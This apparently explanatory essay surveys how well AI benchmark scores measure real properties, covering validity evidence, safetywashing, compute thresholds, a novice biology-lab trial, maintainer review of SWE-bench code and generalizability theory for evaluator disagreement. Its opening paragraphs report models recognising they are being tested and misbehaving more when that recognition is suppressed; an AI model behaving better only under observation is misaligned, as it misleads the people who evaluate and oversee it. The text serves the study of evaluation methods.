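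These results come from models now several generations old. They also show only that a model can recognise a test when asked. A model might not consider the question unprompted, and might not act differently if it did. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated safety tests. That figure leaves out any recognition the model did not put into words, so it is not an estimate of $r$.

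A more direct approach is to change how strongly a model represents that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed such representations in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. This suggests that recognising the tests had made some results look better than they should have, although interfering with a model's internals can have other effects too.

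Ulurmak and Kurban argue that claims about test recognition should state their conditions, denominators and scoring procedures. A 13% rate of spoken remarks and an 83% success rate on direct questions measure different things, and neither measures how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and use. To estimate that difference, an evaluator would need to compare the same kinds of situation in tests and in use, with a scorer that makes the same errors in both.

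## How far benchmark scores track the real property

A benchmark with some unfair questions, a lenient scorer and a little contamination can still be a useful measure of its target property. Researchers judge how useful it is mainly by whether its score agrees with other measures of the same property (convergent evidence), agrees less with measures of other properties (discriminant evidence), and predicts what happens when people use the model (predictive evidence).

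Kearns uses mathematics tests to illustrate two checks on a benchmark's validity. A model that does well on MATH, a set of competition problems, should also do well on FrontierMath, a harder set. But if MATH scores correlate just as well with scores on a geography quiz, they are not evidence of a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. A third check, whether scores predict performance beyond the benchmark, is usually the hardest to make. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that reading "430 of 500 questions correct" as "strong reasoning ability" assumes the result would carry over to other wordings, other formats and real use.

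Few benchmark papers collect much evidence that their scores track the property they are meant to measure. About half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered some, but that share overstates the evidence because it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. The 29 expert reviewers found that 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

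In Bean and colleagues' review, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied at least partly on questions that were easy to get. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

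In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight benchmarks with saturated scores or formatting problems, they compared the model rankings for every remaining pair.

Capability tests ranked models similarly, but tests of different concepts agreed about as well as tests of the same concept. A ranking by reasoning tests therefore looks much like a ranking by knowledge tests. Summarisation was an exception. By contrast, many pairs of safety tests with the same label (refusal, bias or unsafe content detection) had correlations near zero or negative.

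Desai and colleagues also checked individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated a single ability for each model from its answers on both, then a separate ability for each benchmark, and used each version to predict answers they had held back. The table shows how much using separate abilities improved the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
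|---|---|
| Two capability tests of the same concept | 0.012 |
| One reasoning test and one knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two safety tests of the same concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Researchers created tests for it because a model that refuses everything gets full marks for refusing harmful requests. Models that score well on refusal tend to score badly on over-refusal. This discriminant evidence supports labeling the two kinds of test as measures of different properties.

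Weak agreement among safety tests could mean that some of the tests are bad, or that "bias" and "refusal" each cover several properties that needn't go together. Desai and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and don't treat low correlations as proof that the tests are badly made. Either way, a score on one bias test is a poor guide to the score on another.

#### Agreement that comes from the format

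Two tests can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks by answer format: multiple choice, free text that must match a stored answer, and free text scored by an LLM judge. They estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each added to the correlation between two tests. A shared format added about twice as much as a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they counted only LLM judging as a shared format, it added 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

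Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it looks when the tests share errors. Two refusal tests with LLM judges may agree because both judges give higher scores to the same tone. Agreement between a free-text test and a multiple-choice test is better evidence because they have fewer errors in common.

#### A bias test that follows reasoning

BBQ is a test of social bias. One question describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" might be biased, or it might be unbiased but reason badly.

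Rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This difference is modest, but BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in announcements of commercial models. A developer could make a model look fairer in these announcements by making it better at reading short passages.

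### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) had raised this worry about safety tests in general. It found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Later work has made it possible to tell which tests have this problem.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit research institute, analyses results for 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions. It uses a statistical model in which several abilities can contribute to one answer. With two abilities, the standard form is

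$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + d)}},$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $a_1$ and $a_2$ show how much the question depends on each, and $d$ sets how easy it is. Suppose a question has $a_1 = 1.5$ for reasoning, $a_2 = 0.1$ for safety and $d = 0$. A model with both abilities at zero has a 50% chance of passing. One extra unit of reasoning raises this to 82%, and one extra unit of safety to only 52%. The question belongs to a safety test, but it mostly measures reasoning.

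Ai2 did not tell the program which benchmarks were meant to measure what. It found two main abilities, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. These are the correlations for six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tests for | With reasoning | With safety (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.14 | 0.90 |
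| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusal and over-refusal | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

(The last column leaves out the signs because the direction of a statistical factor is arbitrary. Ai2 counts the jailbreak tests as aligned with safety although their correlations are negative.)

Ren and colleagues' worry clearly applies to BBQ, where reasoning accounts for about 72% of the variation in scores (the squared correlation) and safety for less than 1%. The worry applies much less to HarmBench and WildJailbreak, where safety accounts for about 81%.

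On WMDP, a more capable model looks less safe, because the desired result is ignorance of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. This may be right, since a model that knows more could do more harm. But it also means that a developer can't use WMDP scores to tell whether its safety training has improved.

A benchmark's average score can hide differences in what its parts measure. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and scores on these track reasoning more than safety. The same is true of WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts, but its other 2,000 prompts outweigh them in the average.

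It is still unclear how many abilities a safety test measures. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) favors a three-factor model for HarmBench alone, partly because it is simpler than one with a factor for each of the benchmark's seven subject areas. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted statistical models to eight safety benchmarks and report that such benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate strongly, whereas Desai and colleagues often found weak correlations. The two teams used different benchmarks and models, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

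The main analysis in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) assumes that each benchmark measures one ability, and estimates that ability before looking for patterns across benchmarks. According to the paper's appendix, this could distort the patterns if a question rewards two abilities at once. BBQ's questions appear to do this.

Ai2's results cover 100 models, all released by March 2025, and its program can find only abilities that the 16 benchmarks test. The correlations also don't show that safety and capability are separate in principle. A model may need to reason well to notice that a request is harmful, in which case some of the overlap between safety and capability scores comes from the property that safety benchmarks are meant to measure.

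### General ability or model size?

Capability tests correlate so strongly with each other that some researchers have proposed a general ability behind all of them, like the general factor in human intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac reported such a factor in 2024, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results. Kearns argues that this factor is largely a proxy for model size.

Developers set a language model's number of parameters (the numbers it learns in training), and larger models tend to do better on nearly everything. An ordinary factor analysis uses only the scores, so if size raises all of them together, the analysis may indicate a general ability. This problem has no counterpart in people.

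Kearns's *structured capabilities model* puts size in explicitly. In simplified form it has two steps:

$$f = w \log n + u, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = L f + e.$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, and $f$ is a list of abilities that depend partly on $n$ and partly on other factors, $u$. $L$ is a table of how much each test draws on each ability, $x$ is the list of scores, and $e$ is measurement error. The logit function, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where a given improvement in ability adds fewer points.

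He fitted this to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first draws mainly on tasks such as counting objects, the second on reasoning and sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of many steps.

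Kearns's results don't quite establish that the general factor is an illusion caused by size. He also fitted a version with the logit function but without the size term, and its main factors had almost the same shares: 41%, 37% and 14%. So stretching the scores with the logit function seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the size term added little. When he removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something else still makes models good or bad at many tasks together.

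Kearns then tested whether his estimated abilities could predict scores on a task he had left out. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for the number of parameters alone. The improvement on the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The gap between either method and the number of parameters is more useful for judging proxies, because it shows that a handful of other test results predicts a new score much better than size does.

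### Training compute as a legal proxy

The EU's AI Act uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as one proxy for the model's capabilities. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators can assess with benchmarks and other tools. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications.

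Developers can count their own operations fairly accurately, but outsiders have to estimate. One method uses the approximation

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens},$$

because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, slightly over the threshold.

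The other method starts from the hardware:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{share of peak speed achieved}.$$

Suppose an outsider knows that a company used 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the company trained the model for 60 days at 40% of peak speed, the total is about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If it trained for 30 days at 30%, the total is about $0.8 \times 10^{25}$, and the model falls below the threshold. Companies often keep the training time and the percentage of peak speed secret, so two careful outsiders could easily disagree about whether a model is above the threshold.

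A developer with good records can measure training compute very reliably, but training compute doesn't always track capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. A threshold set between those two amounts would have caught only the weaker model. Better training methods can produce more capability from the same compute, and training compute excludes the operations a model uses when it reasons at length before answering.

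Kearns's data, which use parameters instead of compute, support the same conclusion. Model size explained 52% of the variation in scores on the task it predicted best and 12% on the task it predicted worst. Kearns also describes a method by Ruan and colleagues that converts compute into abilities separately for each family of models, because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability for different developers.

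Unlike a benchmark score, compute can be calculated before training begins and isn't affected by memorised answers. This makes it useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it doesn't show that a model below the compute threshold is harmless.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

Finding out what people can do with a model requires measuring outcomes, because correlations between tests, or between tests and model size, don't show it. Biological risk has been a major concern because leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. If those scores carried over to the laboratory, a novice with a chatbot could do work that normally takes years of training.

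*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps in making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a full laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks.

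The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Even if ten people with models had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the researchers' significance test would have given a p-value of about 0.15.

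Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models got there about six days sooner. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

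The chat records show part of what the expert tests leave out. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong in the cloning task. Participants also had to recognise bad answers, ask better questions and do the lab work by hand. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between benchmarks and real-world usefulness. That is fair for the models and novices they tested, since access to models with expert-level scores did not make beginners competent virologists in eight weeks. But the trial doesn't show that benchmarks are useless as predictors, because participants could switch freely between models. To test whether a better score means more help, researchers would have to assign people to models with different scores.

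The result is also weak evidence about current systems, because the models date from the middle of 2025 and later ones may make fewer mistakes with sequences or ask users better questions. More skilled users, teams or a longer period could also change the result. Anyone judging whether AI is dangerous in this field in late 2026 has newer test scores of uncertain meaning and an outcome measured on older models.

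### Passing the tests and writing acceptable code

Researchers can measure outcomes more easily in programming, because software projects already have people who decide whether to accept a change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified judged models' solutions.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Maintainers evidently differ among themselves or over time, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

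After this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, so the adjusted approval rate was a little over 30%. Some rejected changes had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests.

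METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When maintainers checked 27 issues where a model's change had failed, they found only one valid solution that the tests had rejected. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found unfair tests in about 16% of its tasks. If the audit's figure is more accurate, some failed changes were acceptable and the real gap is smaller than 24 points. METR's correction for such cases made little difference, but it relies on the small sample of 27 issues.

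The comparison was also harder on the models than ordinary work would be, because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change include its own tests, which helped the models. The study measured typical performance in one basic setup. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

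There is strong evidence of a gap between test scores and maintainer approval, but only weak evidence that it is widening. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which could mean that the benchmark was becoming a worse measure of useful programming. When METR kept only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

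### Do rankings hold when scores don't?

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who calls benchmarks broken, defends them in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He argues that they mainly give researchers reliable rankings, and that the scores themselves rarely carry over from one dataset to another. Someone choosing between two models may not care that both scores are 24 points too high, as long as the ranking is right.

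His best evidence comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, dominated the field in the 2010s even though researchers competed for years on the same test images. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* recounts that when Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Other researchers made ImageNot, a dataset designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. They trained the main models of the 2010s on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

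Those models all learned from the same training images, but language models learn from different data. Hardt accepts that this weakens his defence, because a worse model may outscore a better one if it has seen more material like the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before the test.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) suggests that task familiarity affects model rankings and that practice before testing can reduce this effect. Without practice, models ranked rather differently on GSM8K and MathQA, although both consist of mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning on each test's own kind of task, the two rankings agreed much better. Models already ranked similarly on GSM8K and a close variant of it, and practice preserved that agreement.

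Ranking models after they practice the task fixes the ranking, but it changes what is measured to how good each model is once a developer has prepared it for the task. For a customer who uses a model without that preparation, the model's existing familiarity with the task is a real advantage.

On popular benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models can change how the top models rank against each other. Hardt compares these leaderboards to elections, in which adding a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins.

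Desai and colleagues' results support Hardt on capability but count against him on safety. Rankings on capability tests are so similar that almost any of the tests will identify the generally stronger models. Rankings on two tests of bias or refusal often differ greatly, so the order depends on which test the evaluator picks.

Even for capability, an overall correlation says little about the top of the table. Suppose two benchmarks each equal a model's true ability plus an independent error with a spread of 5 points. The correlation between them is

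$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 5^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the spread of true ability. Over a wide range of models, with a spread of 10 points, it is 0.8. Among a few leading models with a spread of 2 points, it is 0.14, and the two benchmarks will often put them in different orders. Desai and colleagues' open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Agreement over that range shows that benchmarks can tell strong models from weak ones, but a company choosing between the two best models needs more than that.

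Rankings are also reliable only if the scoring errors are similar for each model, and Young's and Fiedler's work on scorers showed that the errors can differ enough to reverse an order. This may have happened in METR's study, where GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. A team that must maintain the code might well rank Claude Opus 4 higher.

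Some decisions depend on how much of a property a model has, which a ranking doesn't show. A software team planning its review time needs to know what share of a model's changes its maintainers would reject. Biosecurity officials have to judge how much a model would help a novice, and they can't infer this from its rank, because even the model that scores highest on every biology test may help very little, and the one that scores lowest may still help too much.

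## How to find the source of a disagreement and reduce it

Two evaluators who report different scores for the same model can usually find out why by changing one element of the procedure at a time. They keep everything else fixed, swap that element, and record how far the score moves. The order below leaves the expensive part, running the model again, until last:

1. Compare the definitions and ask whether the scores would still differ with unlimited data. If so, choose one definition for the remaining steps.
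2. Apply both analyses to the same marks.
3. Apply both scorers to the same saved outputs.
4. Run the model several times with each harness, using one scorer and one analysis throughout.

Scores also vary when nobody changes anything, so evaluators need repeated runs to know how large a difference is worth explaining. Repeated runs can mislead if the service returns stored copies of earlier replies. This happened in 99.8% of cases when Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked LLM judges to mark the same answers several times. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if he hadn't noticed.

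Comparing results question by question is more informative than comparing averages. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each mark with the official record. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun contained different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's official replies were all blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real replies with low scores. On a third, about 92% of the marks matched, roughly what random sampling would produce.

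### Crossing the changes

Suppose evaluator A tests model P with harness 1 and a lenient scorer and reports 77. Evaluator B uses harness 2 and a strict scorer and reports 53. They then try the other two combinations and test a second model, Q, in the same four ways:

| | Harness 1, lenient | Harness 1, strict | Harness 2, lenient | Harness 2, strict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 77 | 67 | 59 | 53 | 64 |
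| Model Q | 60 | 56 | 56 | 52 | 56 |

If they swap the harness first, P loses 18 points, then another 6 when they swap the scorer. If they swap the scorer first, P loses 10 points, then another 14 when they swap the harness. The order matters because the lenient scorer adds more points with harness 1 than with harness 2. Averaging the two orders attributes 16 points to the harness and 8 to the scorer.

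Statisticians call a table with every combination a *fully crossed design*. In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out *generalizability theory*, a way of analysing such tables. It divides the variance of the scores into *variance components*, one for each factor and one for each interaction between factors. An interaction between model and harness, for instance, means a harness helps one model more than another.

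The calculation starts with a mean square for each effect. P's average is 4 points above the overall average of 60 and Q's is 4 below. There are eight scores, so the mean square for models is 8 × 4² = 128. Harness 1 adds an average of 16 points to P but 4 to Q. The interaction of model and harness shifts each score by a quarter of that 12-point difference, or 3 points, so its mean square is 8 × 3² = 72. The same steps give 8 for the interaction of model and scorer, and 2 for the remainder.

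Even equally good models would have slightly different averages because of the interactions and the noise, so these have to come out:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{model} \times \text{harness}} = \frac{72 - 2}{2} = 35, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{128 - 72 - 8 + 2}{4} = 12.5.$$

The denominators are the number of scores for each pair of model and harness (2) and for each model (4). The full set of components is:

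| Component | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12.5 | 12% | One model is better overall |
| Harness | 32 | 32% | One harness raises all scores |
| Scorer | 16 | 16% | One scorer is more lenient |
| Model × harness | 35 | 35% | A harness suits one model better |
| Model × scorer | 3 | 3% | A scorer favours one model |
| Harness × scorer | 0 | 0% | The scorer's leniency varies with the harness |
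| Remainder | 2 | 2% | Three-way interaction and noise |

Nobody can separate the three-way interaction from noise when each combination has only one score, however large the table is. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), on automatic essay marking, has this limitation even with 14,400 scores.

#### Using the components

The components show which extra work would pay. Harness 1 raises both models, so part of its effect cancels when someone compares them. Only the interactions with the model, and the remainder, disturb the comparison. With $n_h$ harnesses and $n_s$ scorers, the error variance is

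$$\frac{35}{n_h} + \frac{3}{n_s} + \frac{2}{n_h n_s}.$$

The *generalizability coefficient* is the model variance divided by the sum of the model variance and this error. It ranges from 0 to 1. With one harness and one scorer, it is 12.5/52.5, or 0.24. Using ten scorers would raise it only to 0.26, while using four harnesses would raise it to 0.51.

If we want to know whether P's score is above a fixed level, the overall effects of harness and scorer matter too. They add $32/n_h + 16/n_s$ to the error, ignoring the harness–scorer interaction, which is zero here. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) makes both calculations with patients in place of AI models.

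Two models and two harnesses are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a trustworthy estimate. Even real studies can be too small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed five models with four harnesses and four safety benchmarks and found a coefficient of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Its clearest result is that the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance. The benchmarks may measure different properties, in which case averaging more of them would not measure "safety" more precisely.

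The main source of variance differs between benchmarks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran a crossed test on 141 replies from a safety benchmark, using three LLM judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%, though it mattered more for some judges than others. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Any extra budget would therefore be better spent on more judges for the safety benchmark and more questions for MMLU.

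Messing recommends a small crossed pilot before the main test. In the safety example, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. The full design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 5%. The pilot can't show which judge is right, because that takes known answers or human labels.

### What averaging can do

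Suppose $k$ evaluators measure the same thing. Each one's error is $c + u_i$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_i$ is that evaluator's own. The errors $u_i$ are independent of each other and of $c$. Averaging leaves $c$ untouched and divides the variance of the independent part by $k$:

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}.$$

If evaluators' shared error has a spread of 4 points and their independent errors each have a spread of 6, a single evaluator's total error has a spread of $\sqrt{16 + 36}$, or about 7.2. The spread falls to $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$ for the average of four evaluators and to about 4.3 for sixteen, but adding more evaluators can't bring it below the shared 4.

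Evaluators can't see the shared part of their error in their own results. If four of them calculate a margin of error from how much they disagree, they will get about $6/\sqrt{4} = 3$ when the real margin is 5. With 100 evaluators, they would get 0.6 when the real margin is still just over 4. Adding evaluators shrinks the stated margin much faster than the actual error.

The same thing happens when one judge marks many questions. A judge who favours a particular model does so on question after question, so more questions don't help. Anand writes this as a limit on the generalizability coefficient with a single judge:

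$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{system}} + \sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{judge}}}.$$

A system here is a model with a particular prompt. For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the limit was 0.60 when calculated with nine judges and 0.80 with only the six current ones. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable measure, so whether MT-Bench comes close depends on which judges they include.

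Improving the question put to judges can reduce disagreement more than adding judges. When Anand replaced a general marking scheme with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and model answers, the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. When he asked judges which of two answers was better, one judge was enough. Although the judges agreed about the systems, they shared a bias toward the answer shown first, which raised a system's win rate by 8.6 percentage points. An evaluator has to show each pair in both orders to cancel this bias.

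### Several scorers, or one that people have checked

An evaluator who can't tell which scorer is right can report the range. For example, an evaluator using Young's three scorers would report the faithfulness of models' written reasoning as "70% to 83%, depending on the scorer". This range is more informative than any one of the three figures. The true rate may still lie outside it, because all three scorers could err in the same direction, and one bad scorer can widen the range needlessly. The evaluator should therefore choose the scorers before seeing the results.

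Using several scorers also makes it harder for someone to choose a method that gives the answer they want. Messing cites a finding by Baumann and colleagues that someone who can choose the model and prompt for labelling data could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects. He estimates that spreading the work over several configurations would cut the room for gaming by about 43% on Chatbot Arena data.

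Correcting a scorer with a human-labelled sample, as in the Rogan–Gladen formula, can remove an error that every automatic scorer shares, which reporting a range can't do. Correction is the better option when people can agree on the labels, but it doesn't fix errors from the harness.

### More raters or more items

Human labels cost money, so an evaluator has to choose between many items with few raters each and fewer items with many raters each. Most researchers use one to five raters per item, according to the Google Research article *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026). Korn, Welty and two researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology tested whether that is enough.

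Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, built a simulator and fitted it to five sets of real human labels, on topics such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot replies. For each item, the simulator draws a probability for each possible label and uses these probabilities to generate simulated human ratings. Model A's answers follow the same probabilities, and model B's follow a version with added noise, so A is better by construction. They then varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to see which designs could detect A's advantage.

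For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total. That minimum almost always involved more than ten raters per item. Extra items were generally more useful than extra raters for measuring accuracy against the majority label, but more raters were better for *total variation*, which compares the whole spread of opinion.

Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model calls it toxic 90% of the time. The majority label is "toxic" in both cases, so the model's accuracy is unaffected by the difference. Total variation, as Pandita and colleagues define it, is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. But an evaluator with only three raters can't estimate the 60% precisely, because the standard error of that estimate is 28 percentage points. Using twelve raters would halve it to 14.

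Earlier evidence on how many ratings to collect per item seems to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each of $n$ documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. That comparison stops at two ratings per document, so it provides little evidence about ten or more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget.

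The figure of 1,000 ratings is probably too low, because the simulator draws every rating independently, while a real rater who is strict about one comment tends to be strict about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that significant results require more ratings when raters' habits are taken into account. Adding raters also can't correct a flaw in the question, such as instructions that lead everyone to misread "toxic".

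### Common records and official guidance

Evaluators need a record of the settings before they can swap them. Every Eval Ever, the project behind the HELM reruns, is a common format and public database for evaluation results. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and how they calculated the score, and can also hold the individual answers. By May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

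Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of results in the database don't identify the service or software that ran the model, though that choice can change a score. The format allows blank fields because a stricter one would exclude most existing results. The database also keeps conflicting scores, such as LLaMA 65B's 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, and records the different harnesses that produced them.

A good record can reveal a difference in definition straight away. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and evaluators calculate it as $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the total prediction error and $N$ is the length of the text. For the same model and the same $L$, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 when they counted length in tokens and 8.79 when they counted it in words. Evaluators often call both numbers "perplexity".

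The format makes it cheaper to search for the cause of a discrepancy. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the results in the database at up to $370,000, without counting agents or repeated runs. The format doesn't make any score more accurate, and it can't always identify the cause of a discrepancy when the settings are missing. It depends on volunteers and companies to supply them.

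Governments have begun to publish advice as well. The institutes that compared their GSM8K scores in 2024 now work as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide separates the choice of scoring method from the choice of prompts and settings, which evaluators often combine. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The guide also recommends checking LLM judges against human labels, keeping full logs, and tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

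Most of this advice follows directly from known sources of error, but more care is needed with the recommendation to check early results against the developer's published score and investigate large differences. This check catches broken servers, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the scores differ will miss any bug that makes them match. Outside evaluators' scores would then drift towards the developers' scores and lose some of their value as a check. Evaluators can avoid this by looking for bugs just as hard when the scores agree.

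The guide does not cover attempts to break safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. These are areas where harnesses and scorers have produced some of the largest disagreements. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a similar draft until March 2026, presents its practices as voluntary.

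### Agreement without accuracy

Critics of standardisation object that a shared procedure can make evaluators agree without making them right. The averaging formula shows that it can even make the answer worse. The four evaluators' average had an error spread of 5. If their independent errors all come from differences in procedure, and they all switch to the same one of their four procedures, picked at random, they will report the same number. Its error spread will be 7.2, because their independent errors have become one shared error. Readers will also no longer see the disagreement that would have warned them the number might be wrong.

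A standard avoids this only if it is clearly better than the procedures it replaces. The GSM8K exercise met that condition because the institutes fixed bugs that few people would defend as reflecting a different view of mathematics.

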